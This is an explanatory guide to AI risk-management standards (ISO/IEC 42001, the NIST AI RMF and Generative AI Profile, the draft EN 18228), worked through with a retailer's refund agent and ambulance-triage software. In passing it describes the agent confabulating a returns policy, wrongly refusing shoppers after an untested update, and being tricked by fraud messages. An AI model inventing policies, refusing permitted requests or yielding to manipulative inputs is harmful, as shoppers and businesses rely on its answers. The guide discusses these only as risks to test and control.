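Clause 7, on support, requires the company to provide the necessary resources, decide what skills its staff need and keep evidence that they have them. For the engineer who writes the fraud tests, this evidence could be a record of earlier security work. Everyone working under the company's control, including contractors, must know about the AI policy and their part in carrying it out. The company must also control its documents so that staff can find the current version and nobody can alter an old one unnoticed.

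Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans and keeps records to show that it has done so. It monitors whether the controls work and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise. It also has to control relevant products and services from outside, including, in this case, the model itself.

Clause 9 requires the company to monitor its performance, conduct internal audits, and hold management reviews. An internal audit examines whether the management system meets both the standard and the company's own rules, and whether people follow it in practice. The auditor must be objective and impartial, so the head of operations should not audit a system they run. A small company can use someone from finance or hire an outsider, and the audit is a first-party assessment either way. In a management review, top management considers audit results,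 monitoring data, earlier actions, and changes in circumstances, and decides what to improve.

Clause 10 sets out how the company responds when it finds that it has not met a requirement. Suppose the internal auditor discovers that the agent's June update went live without the refund tests. The engineers run the tests at once, and support staff look for shoppers whom the agent wrongly refused after the update. Because running the missed tests does not remove the cause, the company then looks for it and finds that any engineer can publish an update without approval. It changes the publishing software to block untested versions, searches for earlier updates that also went live untested, and checks some months later that the block still works.

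### Common failures

*LAAF* (2026) notes that there is little published evidence on how companies fare with the standard, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Even so, some failures are easy to foresee from the standard's wording.

**The scope can be too narrow.** If the Ohio company limited its scope to the engineers who build the agent, the management system would miss much of the risk, because it would leave out the operations staff who set refund limits and the support staff who hear complaints. The standard permits a scope that covers only part of a company, and CEPA reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. That can be reasonable for a large company with many products. But a company has to take the requirements of interested parties into account when it sets its scope, and an auditor should question a scope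 that leaves out the work the retailer is worried about.

Controls with no owner are hard to spot from outside the organization. A statement of applicability may assign a control to "the engineering team", and each member may assume that a colleague is doing the work. Clause 5 requires top management to assign responsibilities for relevant roles but does not require a named owner for every control, so a document review can miss the problem. It usually becomes apparent when an auditor asks for last month's evidence and nobody has it. The simplest remedy is to assign each control to one post and reassign it whenever the holder leaves.

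A risk register, which lists risks with their ratings and treatments, can become outdated if nobody updates it when the model changes. A company might complete its register in January for one version of a supplier's model. In May the supplier switches to a new version, which may be easier to trick or may refuse more requests. The company's usual release checks don't start because its own code hasn't changed.

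Clause 8 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but the standard does not define "significant". The company should write its own list, which could include any new model version, a higher refund limit, another language and access to more of a retailer's systems. The ISO/IEC draft on impact assessment adds changes in the system's users, data and performance, and in laws and contracts. It recommends reassessing before a change takes effect, which the company can do only if it hears of the change in time, so its contract with the supplier should require advance notice.

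### The objection that the standard sets no safety level

A company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without reaching any particular level of safety. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI in physical systems such as driverless cars, points out that the standard assigns no technical security levels to components and does not certify that a deployed system is safe. The standard does not set error rates either. The Ohio company chose 97 per cent itself, and its own managers accept the residual risk, so a competitor that chose 85 per cent could hold the same certificate.

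The usual reply is that a general standard has to leave such levels to context. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard's defining feature is that it governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to determine which risks are high or unacceptable. This fits Bisconti and Galisai's point that how much error is tolerable depends on how a system is used.

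This reply explains why the standard sets no number, but someone must still choose one. Where no law or contract does so, a careless company can set lenient criteria and follow them faithfully. A buyer who wants to know about the product therefore needs other documents as well. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which takes an assessor through a single system step by step and covers fairness, reliability, data protection and three other subjects. For high-risk systems in the EU, there is also EN 18286. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) explains that this standard addresses the conformity of each AI system rather than the organisation as a whole.

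The retailer can also set the level itself by writing the 97 per cent limit for each group of shoppers into the contract. The company's AI policy commits it to meeting this customer requirement, and an auditor can then ask the company to show how it makes sure the limit is met.

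## Organising risk work with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001, but it is free, and a company can use only the parts it needs. It suits a company that wants a method and has no customers who require certification.

### The four functions

The framework sorts risk work into four functions. Govern covers setting an organisation's policies, responsibilities and tolerance for risk. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding how to respond to them and carrying out the response. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome but does not prescribe how to reach it.

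| Function | Categories | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and processes; accountability and training; workforce diversity and human oversight; risk culture; engagement with outsiders; third-party software and data | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Map | Context; type of system; capabilities, benefits and costs; risks of components; impacts on people and society | The organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge (2.2) |
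| Measure | Methods and metrics; evaluation of trustworthiness; tracking of risks over time; feedback on whether the measurements work | The organisation documents risks that it will not or cannot measure (1.1) |
| Manage | Priorities and responses; strategies to increase benefits and limit harm; third-party risks; monitoring and communication | Managers decide whether development or deployment should go ahead (1.1) |

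Govern applies throughout, because someone has to be responsible for every decision under the other three functions. NIST expects most users to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but it permits any order. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough about the system's context to decide whether to build or deploy it. If the organisation goes ahead, it repeats the work as the system and its uses change.

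The largest category is Measure 2, whose 13 subcategories include safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggestions for reaching the framework's outcomes, and its use is also voluntary.

### Profiles and the risks of generative AI

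A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting, application or technology. A hospital could write one for software that reads X-rays, keeping the subcategories that matter there and adding its own limits. NIST also writes profiles for wider use. The best known is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which covers models that produce text, images and other content. It is usually called the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to the framework's official web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

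The profile defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and then lists suggested actions against them. NIST offers one way of grouping the risks, with data privacy in all three groups:

- Faults in the model or system: confabulation, dangerous or hateful content, harmful bias, and third-party components that nobody has vetted properly.
- Misuse by people: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks, and obscene or abusive content. NIST also puts unhealthy reliance on AI here.
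- Effects on society: environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property.

The list dates from July 2024 and leaves out risks that NIST then considered speculative. On biological weapons, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. It limited that conclusion to the models of the time, so the conclusion does not cover a model released in 2026. NIST is now drafting separate guidance on evaluating uplift, numbered SP 2400-801, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. The suggested actions are also uneven, because the profile's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

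### One risk through all four functions

Confabulation is the profile's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. Most people call this "hallucination", but some commenters told NIST that the term attributes human traits to software. Confabulation happens because a language model predicts likely words, and a likely sentence can be false.

The obvious case for the Ohio company's customer-service agent is an invented returns policy. A shopper asks whether she can return an air mattress she has opened. The retailer's policy does not cover opened mattresses, but the agent tells her she has 60 days to return it. Either the retailer honours the promise and loses money, or the shopper loses out because she relied on it.

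The table shows how the framework applies to this risk. The actions are shortened from NIST's, and the records are examples that a small company could keep.

| Subcategory | Suggested action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Set minimum performance thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy | Dated decision that at most 1 per cent of test answers may misstate the policy, with the reason and the name of the person who can stop a release |
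| Map 2.3 | Compare the system's output with known facts | The retailer's written policy, its date, and a list of common questions it does not answer |
| Measure 2.5 | Verify the sources and citations in the output, before deployment and afterwards | Each test question and answer, the clause the agent cited, the checker's verdict and the model version |
| Manage 4.1 | Set up monitoring after deployment, with attention to confabulation | Weekly log of checked conversations, shoppers' reports and the company's response to each |

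Suppose the company writes 500 test questions, 400 that the policy answers and 100 that it does not. Support staff find 14 false answers, or 2.8 per cent, so the release fails. Only 3 of these are on the 400 answerable questions, while the other 11 are on the remaining 100, an error rate of 11 per cent. Without the list from the Map stage, the company would have seen only the average and might have spent weeks rewording a policy that the agent already quotes correctly.

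The engineers change the agent so that it passes a question to a person whenever it cannot cite a clause. They write 500 new questions in the same proportions, because they might have tuned the agent to the old ones. The agent gives 4 false answers, or 0.8 per cent, so the company can now release it under its own rule. However, with a test of this size, the true error rate could still be about 2 per cent, so the weekly checks have to confirm the result. Manage 1.4 calls for documenting the risks that remain for customers and users. The company therefore gives the retailer the test results and explains which questions still cause trouble.

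### Why nobody can certify a company against it

The framework contains no requirements for a certification body to check. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which categories to apply. As under ISO/IEC 42001, they also set their own risk limits. Measure 2.6, for instance, calls for organisations to show that residual risk stays within their own tolerance.

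Consultants can still write letters saying that a company is "aligned with NIST". Such a letter may be based on careful work, but a buyer should ask which subcategories the consultant examined, what evidence they saw and which subcategories the company left out.

### How it gains force

Contracts are the most direct route. A retailer could write "the supplier shall follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" into its contract with the Ohio company, but the two sides could disagree about what that means. A better clause would name the version and the subcategories, set the 1 per cent limit, and require the supplier to hand over the test results before each release, so that an outside assessor could check compliance.

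Companies that sell AI to the US government may also encounter the framework's vocabulary in tenders, even though no general federal law requires them to use the framework. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) reports that NIST plans more guidance to help federal agencies use the framework when they carry out instructions from the White House budget office. NIST also says that CAISI, its centre for testing models, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

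Courts and regulators may also use a voluntary document to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The older and better-known AI Risk Management Framework could become one too, since a plaintiff can point to a sensible precaution in it that a company never took.

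Texas has written the Generative AI Profile into a statute. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few intentional practices, such as developing AI to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework. A company that discovers its violation through testing or user feedback also has a defence, even if it doesn't follow a framework.

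Following the profile is therefore not enough, because the company must also have found the problem. The Act targets intentional conduct, so the defence would do little for the Ohio company if its agent accidentally misstated a returns policy. That error is more likely to lead to a claim under the contract or consumer protection law.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act relied on the framework more heavily. It covered high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and called for companies using them to run a risk management programme modelled on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that found and corrected a violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with one of those documents. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026, and efforts to replace it continued into 2026. A company that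 plans to rely on the 2024 defence would need to check whether the current statute still includes it.

### Is the framework too vague?

Critics object that NIST's outcomes are too general to check, which is true of some of them. Govern 4.1, for example, calls for policies that foster a "safety-first mindset", and two assessors could read the same policies and disagree about whether they do. Measure 2.1 is easier to check because it calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, and an outsider can see whether that documentation exists.

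Other documents have the same weakness. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST report which found that AI standards often lack clear metrics. NIST sketches a way to evaluate whether a standard meets goals such as minimising harm and promoting public trust. Researchers would compare what happens with a "theory of change", an account of how each step should lead to the next. The proposal is sensible, but it also means that nobody yet has good evidence that companies using the framework cause less harm.

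One argument for flexibility is that AI systems vary. Schlenoff quotes Schneider Electric, an energy equipment maker, telling the White House that self-assessment lets organisations manage risk for their own uses. Companies have an interest in light rules, and NIST chose the quotations for a presentation of its own work. Salesforce, quoted in the same presentation, wanted ways for businesses to demonstrate their efforts, which is hard without fixed criteria.

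The speed of change is a better argument. Schlenoff calls governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" now that agents plan and act by themselves. A detailed list of tests written in January 2023 would probably have covered classifiers and simple chatbots but missed an agent that can pay out refunds.

Vagueness also matters less once a company has written down its own limit and method, as the Ohio company did, because an outsider can check both. The objection is most serious for laws that reward "substantial compliance", because a court would have to decide how much of an optional document is enough.

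### The revision and the new names

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice added to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work, and there was no sign of a public draft by early December.

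The instruction clearly affects Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and may affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. It does not mention Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. A company should keep testing for bias whatever the new text contains, because discrimination law does not depend on NIST's wording. The instruction names only the framework, but the Generative AI Profile also discusses misinformation, so NIST may well revise the profile too. Since the Texas defence refers to the latest version of the profile, a new edition would change what a company has to follow.

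NIST has also renamed the bodies that do this work. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, though FedScoop judged at the time that its main role was largely the same. In May 2026 the institute's consortium of outside organisations became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflects "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) adds that six task groups will carry out the work, including one on a draft standard for testing. The collaboration continues under the new name with more than 280 members, but its new priorities leave less room for safety research.

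The administration's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" in September 2026 also affects NIST's document numbers. Its earlier drafts on advanced models have numbers such as AI 800-2, while the new ones are in the SP 2400 series, such as the November taxonomy of attacks, SP 2400-102. NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still uses the risk framework's old name. Anyone searching for current guidance may need to try both terms.

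### Monitoring, agents and misuse

NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring after deployment, the subject of Manage 4.1. It describes the practices and difficulties NIST found through workshops with practitioners and a review of the research literature. It can help the Ohio company plan its weekly checks, but it does not provide a procedure to follow.

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-written standards, support open protocols that let agents work together, and conduct research on security and identity. According to Schlenoff's slides, no consensus standards for agents exist yet. Standards bodies are also still working on older technology. In GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), NIST's Jesse Dunietz describes having "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate predictive systems when agents arrived.

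The work on identity is the most relevant to a company whose agent spends other people's money. When the Ohio company's agent issues a refund, the retailer's payment system needs to verify which agent is making the request, who authorised it and up to what amount. NIST published a concept paper on these questions in February and received more than 600 emails. Respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols and to show how to handle agents that work across companies or delegate tasks to each other. NIST plans a practice guide with example designs but must first settle the project's scope.

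The draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, appears to have stalled. It describes how developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) should manage the risk that people will deliberately use them to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. No final version had appeared by early December 2026, and NIST's March briefing listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. Developers can still take ideas from the draft, but contracts should not refer to it as settled guidance.

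### Zero drafts and documentation templates

NIST published the first full text from its "Zero Drafts" pilot, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), on 30 July 2026. It contains templates for describing datasets and models consistently, with advice on common difficulties (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026). The templates list the fields a document should or could include. The pilot's other text, on testing, was still an outline in July.

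NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September and expects the next version may be its last before it hands the text to a standards body. Late comments may still influence NIST's contributions at that stage.

The templates will probably help small companies most, since few of them have their own documentation procedures. The Ohio company could use the dataset template for its test questions and ask its supplier for a completed model template. Because the templates are for public documents, the company would need a separate internal file for anything confidential, such as the messages that tricked its agent in fraud tests.

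## Assessing a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

Standards use two different models of risk, and a developer that confuses them may protect itself when the law requires it to protect other people.

ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk in much the same way. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI, keeping its process and adding objectives and sources of risk typical of AI. The steps in that process closely resemble those in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001.

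Product safety standards instead assess risk by the probability and severity of harm. The best known is ISO 14971, for medical devices. The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes the same approach to AI systems and extends it to fundamental rights. Its scope states that the standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

Suppose a company in Porto sells software that sorts ambulance calls by urgency, which the EU AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The account of why an ambulance was late would differ between the two models.

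| | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO 14971 and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm |
| Can a risk be positive? | Yes | No |
| Why a late ambulance matters | The company may lose its contract | The patient may die |
| Insurance against claims | A valid way to share the risk | No help to the patient |

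AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, makes the same point about insurance. It lists risk transfer as a possible response but notes that transfer belongs to managing an organisation's own risks. A company that needs both models can keep a single register with separate ratings for each risk's effect on people and on the company, but a low rating for the company should never offset a high one for people.

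Until prEN 18228 is final, providers can use the ISO process. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, bases its method on ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 31000 and the catalogue of risk assessment techniques in ISO 31010. The steps transfer well if the provider replaces "objectives" with people's health, safety and rights. The ISO documents are much less helpful for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) found that they call for acceptability criteria but give no meaningful guidance on how to set them.

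The European draft may still change. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a retailer's page with a preview of the text, shows that CEN submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. Germany's standards body took comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Under an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. But prEN 18228 may not pass. The related draft on quality management failed its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports. (A later section covers the legal effect of these standards.)

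### Setting the criteria first

The draft covers acceptability criteria before it addresses particular risks. The criteria are rules, set in advance, for deciding whether the provider may accept the risk that remains after its safeguards (the residual risk). The provider must make the criteria objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Clause 4 makes management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria. It also separates the criteria for individual residual risks from those for the overall residual risk.

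The criterion "at most 0.1 serious harms a month" is objective because an outsider can compare it with the evidence, unlike "patients are reasonably safe". As under ISO/IEC 42001, an objective criterion can still be lenient. A limit of one serious harm a month would be more lenient but just as objective.

The draft limits the reasons a provider can give. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the company's profit margin is not a good basis. Better sources include legal limits, sector standards, the record of whatever the AI replaces, and the views of the people who will bear the risk. A note in the draft recommends consultation for this purpose.

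Suppose the ambulance service's records show that human dispatchers caused 12 serious harms over the past ten years, or 0.1 a month, by misjudging the urgency of calls. The Porto company adopts that figure as its limit, on the principle that patients should be no worse off than before. Someone could argue for a stricter limit, but the company has at least given a reason that others can examine. It must also set the limit before it sees its test results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the results already meet.

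### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The analysis starts with the system's intended purpose, which the draft bases on promotional and sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If the Porto company promises in its brochure that the software "works in any language", calls in Ukrainian fall within its intended purpose, even if the manual mentions only Portuguese.

The provider then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which may be intentional or accidental. The draft covers the behaviour of all types of relevant users and interaction with other AI systems. This is broader than the ISO/IEC draft on impact assessment, which stops at the predictable behaviour of intended users. For the ambulance software, foreseeable misuse includes:

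- an overworked dispatcher who follows the software's order without reading the calls
- a caller who exaggerates to get help sooner
- an AI phone assistant that rings on someone's behalf and summarises the symptoms too calmly.

Next, the provider traces how harm could come about. The draft distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and the harm itself. Here is one such chain:

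1. **Hazard:** the company trained the software mostly on heart attacks in which the caller reported chest pain.
2. **Risk scenario:** a woman having a heart attack reports nausea and back pain, and the software rates her call as not urgent.
3. **Hazardous situation:** she waits behind less serious cases.
4. **Harm:** the delay causes permanent damage to her heart.

The software in this chain has not malfunctioned, so a search limited to crashes and bugs would miss the risk. Writing out the chain also shows where the company could intervene. It could change the training data, have someone review calls that the software rates as not urgent, or give waiting callers a quick way to report that they feel worse.

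Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which the draft supports, requires providers to address only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Porto company therefore does not have to analyse a shortage of ambulances, but it does have to analyse any tendency of its software to make the shortage worse for some patients.

### Estimating the risk

Severity depends on the harm at the end of the chain. It doesn't have to be a number, so the Porto company uses a scale in words, where "serious" means death or permanent injury.

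Probability usually combines how often a hazardous situation arises with how often it then leads to harm. ISO 14971's guidance calls these P1 and P2. It is useful to estimate them separately because they need different evidence. The company can estimate P1 by testing the software, while P2 depends on medicine and on how quickly ambulances arrive.

The software handles 20,000 calls a month. The company estimates that it dangerously underrates 1 call in 2,000, which creates 10 hazardous situations a month. Doctors estimate that a tenth of these patients suffer serious harm because of the delay. That is one serious harm a month, ten times the limit, so the company can't release the software without controls.

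Many companies lack such figures and use a matrix instead. In an example from Pouget and Zuhdi, severity is negligible, moderate or significant, and likelihood is unlikely, possible or very likely. Each combination has a risk level, and the company sets a policy on which levels it will tolerate. A matrix works well for sorting a long list of risks but is too coarse for a close decision. For instance, "possible" means a few times in the system's lifetime, and two assessors could disagree about whether one serious harm every five months fits.

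The unit of measurement can also change how large a risk looks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares the chance that one interaction causes harm with the chance that any interaction does so during a year. At the Porto company's limit of 0.1 harms a month, any one call has a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending in serious harm. A sales team would prefer to quote that figure, but the same limit also means about a 70 per cent chance of at least one serious harm in a year.

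The choice of unit matters when the product grows. If the company triples its volume to 60,000 calls a month, the risk per call stays the same but the expected number of harms triples. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower class, and they recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. A criterion should therefore include its unit and the assumed volume. The Porto company could set one limit per call, for the individual patient, and another per month, for the public.

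### Choosing controls in the right order

The draft ranks controls in a hierarchy. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German technical association that also sells consulting on the subject, lists three levels: inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The Porto company's options might be:

| Level | Possible control | Main weakness |
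|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Retrain the software on more varied descriptions of heart attacks | May introduce new errors elsewhere |
| Protective measure | Have a nurse review every call rated as not urgent | The nurse may tire or come to trust the software too much |
| Information | Warn dispatchers about unusual symptoms | Depends on people remembering the warning in a crisis |

VDE holds that Article 9 itself sets no priority among these measures, but the article's wording suggests one. It calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, and for mitigation and control measures only for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

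The company first tries the nurse's review because it is quick to arrange. In trials, the nurse catches 80 per cent of the dangerous errors in time, which leaves 0.2 harms a month. This is still twice the limit, so the company goes back to the design, which comes first in the hierarchy. Retraining halves the rate of dangerous errors, to 1 call in 4,000.

| Stage | Calculation | Serious harms a month | Within the limit of 0.1? |
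|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 | 1 | No |
| Nurse's review | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Review and retraining | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes, with no margin |

The last row assumes that the nurse still catches 80 per cent of the errors that remain. Before retraining, the nurse caught 8 of the 10 dangerous errors a month and missed 2. If retraining removes 5 of the 8 obvious errors that the nurse was already catching, the nurse still misses the same 2, and the risk stays at 0.2. The company therefore has to measure the two controls together. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how their measures interact.

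A control can create a new hazard. If the nurse used to advise callers by phone, someone else must now do that work, or those callers will wait longer. The company should add this hazard to its analysis before deciding that the controls are complete.

A provider may have to keep reducing a risk that is already below its threshold. AESIA's guide allows the provider to accept such a risk and stop, but Article 9's phrase "as far as technically feasible" seems to require more, since engineers can nearly always improve a model a little further. Read literally, the phrase would leave a provider with no clear point at which to stop. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2025) connects the Act's acceptable residual risk with an older principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a provider stop when the burden of reducing the risk further would far outweigh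 the benefit. This reading is more workable, but a provider should still record which design changes it rejected and why.

### When an estimate is wrong by a factor of three

The Porto company's result of 0.1 depends on several estimates, and an error in any of them could reverse the decision. Each of these errors would raise the risk to 0.3 harms a month, three times the limit:

- The software dangerously underrates 3 calls in 4,000 instead of 1.
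- Serious harm follows in 30 per cent of hazardous situations instead of 10 per cent.
- The nurse misses 60 per cent of the errors instead of 20 per cent.

Two such errors together would give 0.9, almost as much as the company first estimated with no controls. The estimates could also be too pessimistic. If the original hazardous rate was really 1 in 6,000, the nurse's review alone would have reduced the risk to about 0.07, and the company could have met its limit without retraining.

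The evidence therefore supports an estimate of between about 0.03 and 0.3 harms a month. The limit lies inside this range, so the company cannot tell whether the software meets it. Releasing the software everywhere because the central estimate equals the limit would be hard to defend. The company could test more to narrow the range, or begin with one small district while it learns more. It could also add controls until its best estimate is about 0.03, so that the risk would still be within the limit if the estimate were wrong by a factor of three.

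An assessor should check whether the developer has done this kind of calculation. A risk file that contains only single numbers can look precise even when they are guesses. (The next section explains how test data support a probability.)

### The overall risk and the review after release

After dealing with each hazard, the provider judges the overall residual risk, because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to too much. Suppose misjudged calls cause 0.1 harms a month, wrong addresses 0.05 and software outages 0.08. Each is within the limit of 0.1 for a single hazard, but together they make 0.23. If the provider's overall limit is 0.2, based on everything that went wrong under human dispatchers, it has to reduce the risk further. VDE notes that a provider may not market a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable.

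Adding the figures works here because the harms are equally serious and the company can count them. Deaths and breaches of privacy cannot be added together this way, so someone has to weigh them against each other and write down the reasons.

After the pre-release review, the company keeps collecting information, reviews it and acts on what it finds. Waiting for harms to occur would leave patients to be hurt, and it would also be slow. Even if the true rate were 0.3 harms a month, there would be about a one in six chance that six months would pass without any. The company can learn much faster by counting hazardous situations. At the estimated rate, the nurse should stop about 4 dangerous errors a month. If the log records 12 in the first month, the true rate of hazardous situations is probably about three times the estimate, and the company can react before many patients are harmed.

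The log doesn't contain the errors that the nurse missed. To find those, the company needs the ambulance service to compare a sample of calls with what the crews or the hospital later found. The company should agree on this with the service before the sale, because afterwards it may have no access to the records.

### Can anyone score interference with a right?

The draft counts interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even when nobody notices or suffers a loss. If a stranger reads someone's personal information without consent, that interferes with the person's privacy "irrespective of whether it generated any material detriment". Assessors have little experience with such harms. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) says that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental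 rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that this creates new challenges for conformity assessment bodies.

AESIA's guide illustrates risk scoring with software that recommends employees for promotion. It rates impact from 1 to 5 and probability from 1 to 3, then multiplies them. Discrimination scores 3 × 3 = 9 and a leak of personal data scores 4 × 3 = 12, both above the limit of 4. Access controls then reduce the leak's score to 4. AESIA describes the exercise as qualitative and subjective, and recommends applying the scale consistently rather than aiming for numerical accuracy.

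Consistency is useful, but multiplying likelihood by impact is misleading because the numbers only rank the levels. A "high" impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a "low" impact of 2. On this scale, an unlikely, high-impact harm and a probable, low-impact harm both score 4, so both pass. Discrimination with an impact of 3 would also pass if the company rated it unlikely. No score can determine whether the company may lawfully leave that risk in place.

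Some legal scholars object that it is contradictory to measure the value of a right. Gasiola and colleagues take the objection seriously. Rights such as privacy are intangible, the same interference can affect two people very differently, and money is a poor measure of freedom of expression. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on rights.

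Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already judge how serious an interference is whenever they weigh one right against another. In one case, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. They conclude that an assessor can rank interferences by severity without measuring them in a unit. This is convincing for severity, but it doesn't justify multiplying the ranks by a probability, because a rank shows only that one interference is worse than another, not by how much.

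There is also a dispute about who should set the limits. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the drafters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret legislation. The consumer group ANEC and the campaign group EDRi agreed that such decisions should "remain within the remit of the democratic process". Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the Commission provide guidance. For example, it could require further investigation when a system's scores for workers differ by 20 per cent between groups, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care. More than two years later, Gasiola and colleagues still found no specific method from the Commission for calculating risk. If neither the drafters nor the Commission sets limits, the decision falls to the provider, which has the strongest interest in setting lenient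 limits.

The draft's definitions offer a better starting point than a single score. They separate absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. No rate of violation is acceptable for an absolute right. For a qualified right, the provider has to establish whether the law permits the interference before discussing how often it happens.

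The firm in Lyon that sells software for ranking job applicants could use three kinds of criteria:

| Possible interference | Form of the criterion | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The software uses an applicant's sex, or a close substitute for it, to rank people | A prohibition | No such input in any version |
| The software shortlists women less often than men with equivalent CVs | A measured limit | A gap of no more than 2 percentage points in tests |
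| A rejected applicant cannot get a person to look again | A required safeguard | Every rejection includes a contact who can change the result |

The firm can count the second kind of interference, so a number is useful there. A gap of 2 points could still be unlawful, so the firm needs a lawyer's opinion as well as a test. An assessor can check the first and third criteria directly, without a probability.

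People affected by the software can improve the list. ETUC describes a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments from Denmark's human rights institute and ECNL, a European organisation that works on non-profit law. The guide recommends structured discussion of severity and likelihood with rights experts and with people who may be affected, or their representatives. Job applicants might point out that twenty employers use the same software, so one flaw could shut a person out of a whole trade. The firm's engineers could easily overlook this because they test one vacancy at a time. The draft also treats people as potentially vulnerable when their livelihood depends on a system's decisions, which would cover many job seekers.

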